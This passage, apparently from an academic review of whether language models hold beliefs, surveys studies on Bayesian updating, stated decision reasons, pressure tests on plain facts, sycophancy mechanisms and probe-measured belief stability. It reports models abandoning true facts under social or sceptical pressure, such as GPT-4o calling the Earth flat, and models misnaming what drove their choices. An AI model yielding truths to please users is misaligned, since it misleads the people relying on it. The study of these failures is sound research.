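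Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from this rule under several ways of taking in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task, from which Chen and colleagues infer that the models' underlying assumptions about the world are wrong in places. In the example, if only 11 per cent of healthy people really test positive, the right answer is about 45 per cent. An answer of 45 per cent would then be correct even though it contradicts the model's own figures, which imply 31 per cent.

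*From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that models from various families and years don't update accurately if they answer without reasoning first. More capable models may come closer without being accurate. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared base models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' theorem more closely. Smolin and Wilder's experiment doesn't test updating, since each case is a single decision with all the evidence supplied at once.

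### Naming the reason for a choice

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) examines whether models can identify what drives their decisions. Models chose between two imaginary drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment). Each drug was better than the other in at least one respect. The model had to pick the drug that would do more for patients over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Other versions involved public policies and software. The study covered four small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini, each with and without extended reasoning.

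They fitted a formula much like Smolin and Wilder's to each model's choices:

logit Pr(choose A) = β₀ + the sum, over the four attributes, of β × *d*

Here *d* is the number of levels by which drug A beats drug B on an attribute, and each attribute has its own weight, β. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.4 for durability, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and two levels better on durability, and the drugs are equal on adherence. The total is 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the model should choose A about 79 per cent of the time. Efficacy is the decisive attribute under this formula because it adds the most to the total.

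On new problems, the formula matched 80.4 per cent of the models' choices. A rule that weighted all attributes equally did about 11 per cent worse. But the attribute a model named as decisive matched the formula's decisive attribute only 61.0 per cent of the time. When the model was asked separately to score how decisive each attribute was, the match was 61.3 per cent.

The difference between 80.4 and 61.0 per cent somewhat exaggerates the models' failure to report their reasons. When the formula predicts the wrong drug, the attribute it identifies favours the drug the model rejected, so a model that sensibly names an attribute favouring its own choice can't match the formula. If no matches came from these cases, the rate in the remaining ones was 61.0/80.4, or about 76 per cent. Some of the other mismatches occurred when the two most important attributes had similar weights. Models disagreed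 with the formula 42.0 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where these weights were closest, against 11.0 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

Some of the disagreement was real, though. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases from three settings where the model named a different attribute from the one the formula identified, and removed one of the two from the problem. Removing the formula's attribute changed the model's choice 59.2 per cent of the time, and removing the model's changed it 36.0 per cent of the time. The model's stated reason often mattered, but the formula was a better guide to what mattered most. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, models named symmetry in only about 0.3 per cent of cases, which suggests they weren't naming attributes at random.

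Freedman and Toni call what they found "superficial belief", borrowing from Schwitzgebel's superficialism. They mean that the models act as if certain priorities guided this kind of decision, but can only partly identify those priorities. They do not claim that these priorities connect to any wider beliefs the models have.

### Whether the results conflict

Differences between the models explain some of the disagreement. Pal and colleagues tested models with as few as 8 billion weights and none newer than 2025, while Smolin and Wilder got their best results from models released in 2026. The weaker models in the later study had some of the same faults, including trouble with bets. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models of its time, so capability probably isn't the whole explanation.

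Reasoning before answering may also affect the results. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer, whereas one of Pal and colleagues' confidence measures required a single-letter reply, so Pal and colleagues may have compared a model's immediate answer with a more considered bet. However, Yamin and colleagues found little difference between GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning effort.

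Most of the remaining disagreement disappears once we separate the kinds of consistency. Imagine a model that ranks patients by risk in the same order whatever the question, but always states twice the probability it acts on. Its concordance would be perfect, but it would turn down bets that its stated probabilities made attractive, as Pal and colleagues observed. It might also update badly on a new test result, and say that a patient's age determined its decision when his blood pressure did. An observer could still predict which patients it would screen.

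Dispositionalists can weigh these failures differently. Misnaming a reason seems the least serious. A man who buys a house for its garden, but sincerely says he bought it for the price, still believes that the house has a garden. Betting against one's own stated probability is worse, because acting on a belief is one of the central dispositions that make it up. Pal and colleagues' experiment is therefore worth repeating on a model like GPT-5.6 Terra, with the market's probability also shown in the confidence question, so that the model has the same evidence when it states its confidence as when it bets. If it still bet on the wrong side, its good scores in Smolin and Wilder's test would not extend to markets.

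A representationalist will point out that *z* is a number in the observers' formula, and that nobody has shown that it exists anywhere in the network. Smolin and Wilder don't claim otherwise, but they suggest that researchers can use a behavioural test to work out what to look for. For example, they could train a probe to predict *z* from a model's activations, then shift the activations towards a higher *z*. If all thirteen decisions changed together, the network would probably contain a single state that functions as a degree of belief. If only the stated probability changed, the decisions must depend on something else.

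## Models argued out of plain facts

Smolin and Wilder never argued with their models, so their results don't show how long a model would keep an answer if someone disputed it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) argued with sixteen models about five plain facts, such as the Earth being round. Every model gave up at least one of them, either by endorsing a falsehood it had at first rejected or by withdrawing its judgment.

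### How much depends on a belief

Sokol and colleagues distinguish how sure someone is of a claim from how central it is to the rest of what she believes. Nora may be certain that she had toast for breakfast, but if she learned she was wrong, she would have to revise almost nothing else. If she learned that the Earth was flat, she would have to give up much of what she believes about time zones, navigation and astronomy, and stop trusting most of the people and books that taught her. A core belief is one that she couldn't give up without changes this large. The most central beliefs help to determine what counts as evidence. Ludwig Wittgenstein called these hinges, and one of his examples was "I have hands".

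This leads to a prediction about someone who believes X, accepts Y during an argument, and then sees that Y implies that X is false. If X is core, she should keep it and suspect Y, even if she can't find the mistake. For example, people still believe that things move after hearing Zeno's arguments that nothing can, though few can say exactly what is wrong with those arguments.

The five claims were that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Apollo landings were real, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The researchers consider the Madrid claim the least central. They chose all five for their role in human knowledge, and acknowledge that this doesn't show the claims are central for a model.

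### Twenty turns of pressure

The first eight models were available in October 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second eight were their successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each conversation began with a falsehood, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, which the model rejected. The researchers had twenty challenges to use, one per turn, and held five separate conversations for each model and claim, or 400 in all. The challenges were of four kinds:

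- Epistemic challenges argued that the model only repeats training data it can't check, so it doesn't know the claim is true.
- Relational challenges made agreement a matter of friendship or trust.
- Concession exploitation took something the model had already admitted, for example about its lack of certainty, and demanded that it apply this to the claim.
- Meta-argumentative challenges criticised the way the model was arguing and left the claim itself aside.

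None of them offered any evidence about Spain, the Moon or arithmetic. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment, but not if it expressed uncertainty while still affirming the fact.

The October models typically abandoned the correct answer within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough to make all eight models do so. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted Barcelona as the capital of Spain after the user persuaded them that friends should trust each other. After GPT-4o declared the Earth flat, it described ships shrinking into the distance without dipping below the horizon.

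Some of the February models resisted this kind of pressure. They pointed out the contradiction the user was setting up, rejected its premise, and kept to the fact even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But sceptical arguments still persuaded them. A model would first concede that its confidence only reflected the statistics of its training data, then apply this to the claim in question, and finally withdraw the claim. The most resistant models gave way only after the researchers had also described the models' own habits of argument to them.

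Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models maintained a claim while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they ran out of rebuttals. No model that withdrew the claim had said that it couldn't answer the argument but still thought the Earth was round. The researchers see this as evidence that these claims aren't core beliefs for these models, though not that the models have none.

### What the scoring leaves out

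A single failure in the five conversations about a claim was enough to count. A model with a 10 per cent chance of giving way in each conversation would have a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of doing so at least once in five, and a 93 per cent chance in the 25 conversations about all five claims. These figures assume that the conversations are independent, but the researchers set the temperature to zero, so they may have learned little more from five conversations than from one. They acknowledge that their method shows only that failures occur, not how often.

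They also describe the procedure inconsistently. In one place they write that every dialogue continued for all twenty turns, and in another that they stopped each dialogue as soon as the model gave in. Only the first procedure could show whether a model later returned to the fact.

Counting suspended judgment as giving way matters more. The sceptical argument about training data applies equally to every claim, so it gives no more reason to think the Earth is flat than round, and could at most justify suspending judgment. The argument has some force, since the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents about the Kansas vote couldn't tell that it had learned a falsehood. A model that suspends judgment may have taken a reasonable argument too far, whereas one that asserts the Earth is flat has made a mistake that the argument can't justify. Sokol and colleagues don't separate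 these two responses in their results. One of their examples is hard to place in either group, because GPT-4o said only that it was reasonable to accept the user's claim about the Moon landings.

Schwitzgebel would also count suspended judgment against belief\*, since his third condition is that a model rarely denies the claim or says it doesn't know. But this experiment doesn't measure how often models do either. The researchers also didn't try the same pressure on claims that models accept just as confidently but that have few consequences, so nobody can tell whether central claims had some extra protection that wasn't quite enough.

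### How often models give way

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured how often models give in to pressure. They asked eight models 200 questions with extended reasoning switched off, then pushed a particular answer for three more turns. On plain facts, the models had adopted the wrong answer by the last turn in only 1.3 per cent of conversations. How they pushed made little difference. Across all types of question, repeating the answer succeeded 15.0 per cent of the time, compared with 12.9 per cent for fallacious arguments and 13.2 per cent for emotional appeals.

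These results are compatible with those of Sokol and colleagues because the conversations here were much shorter, the script didn't adapt to the model's replies, and suspending judgment didn't count as adopting the answer. Most of the models were also newer. Older models did worse on harder material. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o kept its correct answers in only 27.32 per cent of cases after three turns of misleading persuasion on a demanding multiple-choice test.

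Yang and colleagues also found that models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5 per cent of conversations about difficult logic puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5 per cent of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve. Many apparent changes of mind are therefore poor evidence of lost beliefs, because the model had probably never settled on an answer. When two of the models reasoned at length, they solved nearly all the puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer.

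Sokol and colleagues tested no people. They predict that people given the same script would more often concede the argument but keep the claim, and that those who did change their minds would do so in more varied ways. This is plausible, but people also give wrong answers about plain facts under pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another, after several actors had all named the same wrong line. About three quarters of the participants went along with the actors at least once, which would count as failing under the rule used for the models. Overall, participants went along on only about a third of the trials where the actors were wrong.

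### The masking reply

Asch's participants could see the lines, and many said afterwards that they had known the right answer, so it would be odd to conclude that they had no belief about which line matched. Similarly, a language model that gives way in an argument may never have believed the claim, may have believed it and lost the belief, or may still believe it, and the transcript doesn't settle which. People can easily lose beliefs that they really held. If Nora believes that a friend lives in Germany, she stops believing it when he tells her that he has moved away.

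The masking reply is that the model still has the belief, but sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, keeps it from showing. Models learn this tendency because developers train them partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Sycophancy would then mask the belief much as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. Packing can be removed, whereas a model's agreeableness is in its weights, along with what it has learned about geography. This difference needn't defeat the reply, because Joe's stinginess is part of Joe and can still mask his belief about the beer.

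However, this reply makes claims about GPT-4o's beliefs impossible to refute with transcripts. If GPT-4o says that the Earth is flat after an appeal to friendship or a sceptical argument, a defender can say that the appeal or argument masked its belief that the Earth is round. Someone else could equally claim that GPT-4o believes the Earth is flat, and that training it to sound like an encyclopaedia usually masks this belief. Each can dismiss any conflicting answer as the product of abnormal conditions.

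The defender can avoid this by saying in advance which conditions are normal, such as those in which the user asks a sincere factual question, gives no opinion, and doesn't reward agreement. An appeal to friendship would then excuse a false answer, but a false answer to a plain question would count against the belief. She would also have to decide whether sceptical arguments are normal. If they are, the February models' failures count, and if they aren't, she needs a reason to exclude them other than the models' failures. Agreeableness explains well why a model would accept Barcelona to please a friend, but it explains less well why a model that refuses to do that would withdraw a fact when it runs out of replies.

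### Hidden beliefs and lost beliefs

An experimenter could ask again in a new conversation, but almost any model would pass this test, because the new conversation starts from the same weights. Sokol and colleagues in effect ran the test, since their models began each of the five conversations by rejecting the falsehood. This is good evidence that the model's general disposition to reject it remained, but it doesn't show what happened in the conversation where the model gave way.

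To find that out, the experimenter should stay in the same conversation, change the subject, and set a task that depends on the claim. In an example from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model denies that swimming straight after eating causes dangerous stomach cramps, but gives in after three rounds of pushback. The experimenter could then ask it to plan a children's pool party. If it schedules lunch just before the swim, it was probably only agreeing with the user. If it leaves an hour between them, the change affected more than its answer to the question, although the model might still be playing along.

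Another test is to remove the person the model might be trying to please. Asch's participants went along with the actors much less when he let them write their answers privately. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four recent models that the score depended only on accuracy, and that either the user or only an independent grader would see their answers. A user's false suggestion shifted the models' answers about as much in both cases. The same suggestion shifted them far more when the prompt attributed it to a credible source instead of the user.

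Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts is largely a failure in a generally useful process. Models revise their answers in response to what they read, but they give too much weight to a user's unsupported opinion. If so, the model has changed its belief on poor evidence, at least for that conversation, and isn't hiding anything. A defender of masking can reply that a model might keep up the mask even when the user isn't looking, as some polite people praise their hosts even in private. But the experiment makes it harder to claim that the model would answer differently if the user weren't looking.

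*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines the activations of twelve models with public weights as they give in to users. Pandey found that many of the same attention heads respond to false statements both when the model assesses a statement by itself and when a user asserts it. Silencing the shared heads in a small model, Gemma 2 2B, raised its rate of agreement with users' errors from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed (69 and 70 per cent). So these heads normally limit agreement with users' errors. Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway, as the masking reply would predict.

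Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B the user's stated opinion reaches the last token's activations several layers before the network's answer is fixed. Attention heads that would normally retrieve the right answer then retrieve the user's answer instead. Disabling a few of the heads that carry the opinion removed most of the sycophancy. The network seems to be diverted before it retrieves the right answer, rather than retrieving it and then suppressing it. A dispositionalist could say that the model keeps its dispositional belief while its occurrent thought is wrong. But when the user merely asks "Are you sure?", different heads suppress the model's original answer, which looks more like masking.

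The answer may also vary between models. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that in one model with 8 billion weights, the activations showed a shift towards the user's view that wasn't visible in the text, while in another the shift may have been mainly in word choice. These methods need access to the weights, so outsiders couldn't apply them to most of the models that gave way in the twenty-turn arguments.

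### Stubbornness and reliability

A model that never changed its answer under pressure would pass the test that these sixteen failed, but it might be a worse candidate for belief. Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, argues that believing something requires the capacity to revise it rationally in light of evidence. If the Spanish government moved to Barcelona and every newspaper reported it, a system that could only keep answering "Madrid" would be steady, but on this view it wouldn't believe that Madrid was the capital. Sokol and colleagues expect a core belief to survive only pressure that comes without evidence.

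Under Bayes' theorem, the same testimony can justify changing one answer but not another. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and another answer 0.1. A source then names the other answer. The source is right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong options at random. It would name that answer with probability 0.9 if the answer were right, and with probability 0.1/9 if the model's answer were right, so its testimony is 81 times as likely in the first case. The odds of the other answer against the model's own rise from 1:6 to 81:6, and the model should switch. If the odds had started at 1:1,000,000, as they might for 2 + 2 = 5, they would rise only to 81:1,000,000, and the model should keep its answer. A user is about as likely to appeal to friendship whether the claim is true or false, so the appeal shouldn't change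 the odds, however often the user repeats it.

Real models don't discriminate this well. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 3 4B factual questions and then politely doubted each answer. It kept a right answer on 31 per cent of the questions, gave up a right answer on 21 per cent, and corrected a wrong one on 11 per cent. Its accuracy fell from 52 to 42 per cent. If it had made the same corrections without giving up any right answers, its accuracy would have risen to 63 per cent.

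Making models harder to persuade can stop them from accepting true corrections as well as false ones. Shapira and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Sonnet 5 on questions where half the suggestions corrected the model and half misled it. Opus adopted 21 per cent of suggestions from users and 27 per cent of those from sources described as reliable, while Sonnet adopted 78 and 98 per cent. If the figures weight both halves equally, Opus rejected at least 46 per cent of the true corrections from reliable sources, and Sonnet accepted at least 96 per cent of the false ones.

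The two tendencies also seem to depend on some of the same weights. The researchers set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small models, choosing them only for their contribution to sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users, but they also became less likely to accept correct answers from reliable sources. The February models' greater resistance could therefore reflect better judgment or just a lower tendency to change any answer, right or wrong. Testing this would require repeating the twenty-turn arguments and including some in which the user is right and has evidence.

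## How well a belief survives alongside the model's other beliefs

A model can find two claims equally probable but hold one less securely. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives the same support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They call its belief about Oslo less stable, because only that belief has a rival the model finds plausible. They try to measure stability from a model's activations before challenging it, and then test whether its less stable beliefs change more under challenge. The twenty-turn arguments about core beliefs couldn't show this, because they didn't compare claims that a model accepted equally strongly.

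### High probability and stable probability

The measure draws on formal epistemology, which studies belief using logic and probability. According to the Lockean thesis, to believe a claim is to have a high enough degree of belief in it. If the threshold is 0.9, Nora believes that there is beer in the fridge when her degree of belief is 0.95, but not when it is 0.75.

If any high degree of belief counts as a belief, a person's beliefs can be inconsistent. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one will win. Nora's degree of belief that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so on this view she believes it will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket. She also believes that one of them will win. These 101 beliefs can't all be true, although there is nothing wrong with her probabilities.

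The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, in *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, proposes that belief is stably high degree of belief. Pettigrew, in *Comments on the Humean thesis on belief*, gives a version of the condition as a formula. Someone believes *X* if and only if

Pr(*X* | *Y*) > *r* for every *Y* that she doesn't rule out

Here *r* is the threshold, and Pr(*X* | *Y*) is the conditional probability of *X* given *Y*, which is her degree of belief in *X* supposing that *Y* is true. (*Y* must have a probability above zero.) In the lottery, Nora has no more reason to rule out one ticket than another, so she doesn't rule out that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. If it is one of those two, the probability that ticket 1 loses is only 0.5. She therefore doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose, and the contradiction disappears.

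Leitgeb shows that on his theory a person believes whatever follows logically from her beliefs, and that the Lockean thesis still holds. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains how his theory and the Lockean thesis fit together. Several claims may be stable enough to be the strongest thing a person believes, and choosing one of them amounts to choosing a Lockean threshold.

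*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that requiring beliefs to be stable may leave people with too few beliefs for real life. Pettigrew lists two further problems. One is that, under this requirement, an author is wrong to believe every sentence in her book while writing in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. The other is that a person can lose a belief just by dividing up the possibilities more finely. Suppose *r* is 0.5, Nora's degree of belief that there is beer in the fridge is 0.8, and she distinguishes only between beer and no beer. She believes there is beer. Now suppose she distinguishes ten brands, exactly one of which is there if there is any beer, and gives each a probability of 0.08. She doesn't rule out that the fridge contains either the first brand or no beer. If it does contain one or the other, the probability of beer is 0.08/0.28,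 or about 0.29, so she no longer believes there is beer, although she has learned nothing about the fridge.

*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects the idea that rational beliefs should be stable in anything like Leitgeb's sense. Dies and her co-authors use stability to describe models, not to judge how rational they are, so they can avoid that dispute. But their score also depends on which other claims are under consideration, so the problem with the brands of beer still applies.

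### Counting the claims a belief survives

On Leitgeb's condition, the model in the example doesn't believe that Oslo is in Norway. It hasn't ruled out Sweden, and the probability that Oslo is in Norway given that it is in Sweden is zero. A single failure like this is enough, however many other claims leave the belief intact. Dies and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a proportion, which they call graded belief stability:

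γ(*P*) = (number of other claims *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of other claims *x*)

*P* is the belief, *t* is the threshold, and the other claims are all those in the test that the model doesn't reject, including those on which it suspends judgment.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and there are ten such claims. The probability of *P* stays at 0.6 or more given any one of seven of them, but falls to 0.45, 0.3 and 0 given the other three. The belief therefore has a stability of 0.7. It is unstable under the all-or-nothing version, as is a belief that survives nine of the ten claims, or none. The graded version gives these beliefs different scores, but it doesn't measure how far the probability falls below the threshold, so a fall to 0.45 lowers the score as much as a fall to 0.

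### Reading "given" from the activations

The researchers used three sets of statements, about which countries cities are in, which conditions drugs treat, and what words mean. Each set contains true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and false ones. It also contains statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which are neither true nor false. The sets have about as many negated statements as affirmative ones, to guard against the trouble some earlier truth probes had with negation.

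The researchers' truth probe had three labels, "true", "false" and "neither", and gave each a probability, with the three adding up to 1. "Neither" was for the statements about invented things. The researchers trained the probe on a little over half of the statements and used about a fifth to adjust its raw scores into calibrated probabilities. They then applied it to the rest, which mentioned none of the same cities, drugs or words. If "true" was the most probable label, they counted the statement as one of the model's beliefs. If "false" was, they counted it as rejected, and if "neither" was, they took the model to be suspending judgment. A false statement could therefore count as a belief if the probe labeled it "true".

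They set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gave to anything it classified as a belief. If a model had just three beliefs, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.81 and 0.52, its threshold would be 0.52.

The researchers trained a second probe to estimate the conditional probabilities. For each belief *P* and each other claim *x* that the model didn't reject, they ran the sentence "Given *x*, *P*" through the model. They had trained the probe on similar sentences, which they labelled using a rule from the logicians Cooper and Cantwell. Under this rule, the sentence is neither true nor false if *x* is false, and otherwise has the same label as *P*. They used the probability that the probe gave to "true" as Pr(*P* | *x*). One model, Gemma 2 9B, didn't reject 1,211 statements about cities and believed 626 of them, so scoring it on that subject required 626 × 1,210 = 757,460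 sentences.

### Twelve models and three subjects

The twelve models had between 3 and 72 billion weights, and none was newer than March 2025. The table shows the median across models for each subject, except in the row that counts models.

| | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in stability explained by strength of belief | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| Average stability of a model's beliefs | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
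| Distance from probabilistic coherence | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more under challenge | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Extra movement per challenge, in percentage points | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The first row compares stability with the strength of each belief, meaning the probability of "true" that the probe gave to *P* alone. The researchers fitted a flexible curve to predict stability from strength, and tested it on beliefs not used in the fitting. In every subject, the curve left more than half of the variation in stability unexplained. If one model's belief in a claim was less stable than its strength suggested, other models' beliefs in that claim tended to be too. The correlation between models in this unexplained variation was positive for 99 per cent of pairs, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31.

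Eleven of the twelve models had their most stable beliefs about cities. Larger models weren't consistently more stable than smaller ones. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were more stable than the base models they came from in 28 of 36 comparisons.

To test coherence, the researchers asked whether the probe's numbers for *P*, *x* and "Given *x*, *P*" could all come from a single assignment of probabilities. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs passed for any combination of model and subject. But the numbers usually needed only small adjustments to become coherent, typically 1.5 percentage points for cities and 5 or 6 for the other subjects. The test covers one pair at a time, and a set of beliefs can be coherent in every pair without being coherent as a whole. The researchers also acknowledge that a small adjustment can matter a lot when a probability is close to the threshold.

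For the last two rows, they paired beliefs of nearly equal strength but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?". After each challenge, they recorded the probability the model gave its original answer, which should change more for the less stable belief. For example, if the probability for one belief goes from 0.95 to 0.85, then 0.90, then 0.70, it changes by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, an average of about 0.12. If the probability for the other belief in the pair goes from 0.95 to 0.93, then 0.94, then 0.90, the average change is about 0.02.

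Less stable beliefs went with more movement, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. If the combinations were independent and stability made no difference, the chance of 30 or more would be about 1 in 29,000. They aren't independent, because every model answered questions drawn from the same statements, so the true chance is higher by an unknown amount. The individual results are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below it in one, and included zero in the other 24. The differences were mostly small, and the measure counts any movement, including a model becoming more confident in its answer, so it doesn't show how often a less stable belief led a model to change its answer.

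### A threshold of one third

Because the probe chooses among three labels, "true" can be the most probable label with a probability just above one third. The thresholds ranged from 0.557, for one Mistral model on cities, down to 0.357, for another on drugs. They were below 0.5 in at least 20 of the 36 combinations, including all twelve for words. With a threshold of 0.357, a belief counts as surviving if the probe gives "true" 0.36 and "neither" 0.60. Few people would say that Nora still believes there is beer in the fridge if she thinks the claim is much more likely not to be true than to be true.

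Each threshold also depends on one statement, the weakest of several hundred beliefs. If the probe misreads that statement, the threshold is wrong for every other belief. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but the researchers wanted to base the threshold on the model's beliefs rather than their own judgment. Setting thresholds this way probably doesn't explain why beliefs about cities were the most stable, since the thresholds for cities were generally the highest and so the hardest to stay above.

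### Whether "Given *x*, *P*" measures conditional belief

The probability that a conditional sentence is true can differ from the corresponding conditional probability. Suppose a model gives *x* a probability of 0.6 of being true and 0.4 of being false, and gives an unrelated claim *P* probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The conditional probability of *P* given *x* is still 0.8. But on the Cooper–Cantwell rule, "Given *x*, *P*" is true only if *P* is true and *x* isn't false, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the belief in *P* would not survive *x*, even though the two claims are unrelated.

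Dies and colleagues say that their number isn't strictly a conditional probability. They keep it because it is on the same scale as the threshold, and because they want a shift from "true" towards "neither" to count against a belief. They also tried a second method, which takes the probability of "*x* and *P*" and divides it by the probability that the conditional is either true or false. In the example the divisor is 0.60, and 0.48/0.60 gives the correct answer, 0.8. The two methods ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81. But under the second method nearly all the scores were close to 1, and less stable beliefs moved more in 26 of the 36 combinations, compared with 30 under the first. Another weakness of the second method is that its scores changed when the sentence was written as "*P* and *x*" instead of "*x* and *P*".

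The training labels are a more basic problem, because under the Cooper–Cantwell rule they depend only on whether *x* is true and whether *P* is true, not on whether one is evidence for or against the other. "Given that Oslo is in Sweden, Oslo is in Norway" and "Given that Oslo is in Sweden, Paris is in France" both get the label "neither", because the first half is false. The labels therefore can't teach the probe the difference that the researchers' own example was meant to illustrate. The model's activations might still represent the conflict between the two claims about Oslo, and the probe might happen to detect it, but its training doesn't reward this.

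The formula also gives every claim the same weight. If a model doesn't reject 1,211 statements about cities, a single rival lowers the stability of the belief about Oslo by 1/1,210, which is less than 0.001. Yet in the typical model, the average belief about cities failed to survive 12 per cent of the other claims. Nearly all of those claims were about other cities, and the model suspended judgment on roughly half of them, which put them in the "neither" category that the probe had learned from invented places. A coherent believer wouldn't become less sure where Oslo is after being told where Surat is, so something other than rival claims must cause most of the instability. An unfamiliar name in the first half of a sentence may push the activations for the whole sentence towards "neither". The researchers suggest that the opening claim can have this effect.

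This doubt remains even though the numbers are nearly coherent. A probe whose output depended on *P* but not on *x* would also give nearly coherent numbers, because supposing something irrelevant doesn't change a coherent believer's view of *P*.

### Many readings of one belief

The number of readings could also explain why stability carries information that strength doesn't. For the claims that the model doesn't reject, the correct label for "Given *x*, *P*" is nearly always the label for *P*. The second probe therefore reads *P* about a thousand times, each time after a different opening, while the measure of strength reads it once. If each reading is noisy, a score based on a thousand of them will be a more reliable guide to how strongly the model believes *P* than a single reading.

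Suppose the probe gives two beliefs a strength of 0.8 each, but the readings are noisy and the beliefs' steady values are 0.9 and 0.7. Across a thousand sentences, the weaker belief will fall below the threshold more often, so it will get a lower stability score. It may also move more under challenge simply because it is weaker. The results would look much as they do in the table even if no belief depended on any other. Single readings are noisy, which is why Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from many answers rather than one.

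The models might also agree with one another because they all hold certain claims weakly, such as a claim about an obscure drug, and a single reading might miss this. Agreement could also come from awkward wording or from what the models' training texts have in common. The researchers tested every model on the same statements with the same kind of probe, and they accept that agreement alone can't separate the effect of relations among a model's beliefs from that of the statements or the measurement. They shuffled the scores among the statements and found that the agreement wasn't due to chance, but this test can't show what caused it.

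A second type of probe largely reproduced the results. A third type, which is less suited to three labels, showed weaker differences between subjects and a less consistent link with behaviour.

Two further experiments would help decide between these explanations. The researchers could match beliefs on the average of many probe readings, or on how confidently the model first answers, instead of on a single probe reading. If the less stable beliefs still moved more, stability would be distinct from strength. They could also compare claims that are relevant to *P* with claims that aren't. If only the relevant claims changed the probability of *P*, and in the right direction, the probe would be detecting coherence among the model's beliefs.

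### From an internal measure to a disposition

Even if stability turns out to be a better measure of strength, its link with behaviour is interesting. Resistance to challenge is a disposition, and researchers usually test for it by challenging the model. Dies and colleagues instead predicted it from activations recorded when nobody had disputed anything. Their prediction was only slightly better than a guess for most single beliefs, but it concerned the kind of steadiness that Schwitzgebel includes in his definition of belief\*.

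Steadiness also has a history in accounts of belief as a disposition. Leitgeb named his thesis after David Hume. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise* describes the philosopher Louis Loeb as emphasizing that belief, for Hume, is steady and dispositional, whereas readers often take Hume to mean that a belief is an especially vivid idea. The reviewer thinks Loeb's interpretation takes some effort to find in Hume's text.

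Leitgeb's kind of stability still differs from the kind that shows in conversation. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a belief's stability under suppositions at one time isn't a complete rule for whether it should persist when someone learns something. It adds that Leitgeb leaves open what psychological processes would make a belief stable. The researchers also chose a question, "Are you sure about that?", that isn't one of the claims *x* in the formula, to see whether stability would carry over to a different kind of pressure. To test the formula more directly, they could state *x* in the conversation and ask about *P* again. A model told that Oslo is in Sweden should be less likely to say that it is in Norway, and one told where Surat is should answer as before.

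Dies and colleagues advise against maximising stability, because a model can also hold a false belief steadily, as the model trained on false documents about the Kansas vote did.

A representationalist would want to know whether the model uses whatever the probe detects. So far the evidence is only correlational. Nobody has shifted a model's activations to make one belief more stable without changing its strength, then checked whether the model gives up that belief less easily. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use calls for such an experiment. If it succeeded, the steadiness that a dispositionalist counts as part of believing would have an identifiable cause inside the network.

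## Which thing has the belief: the model, the conversation or the character

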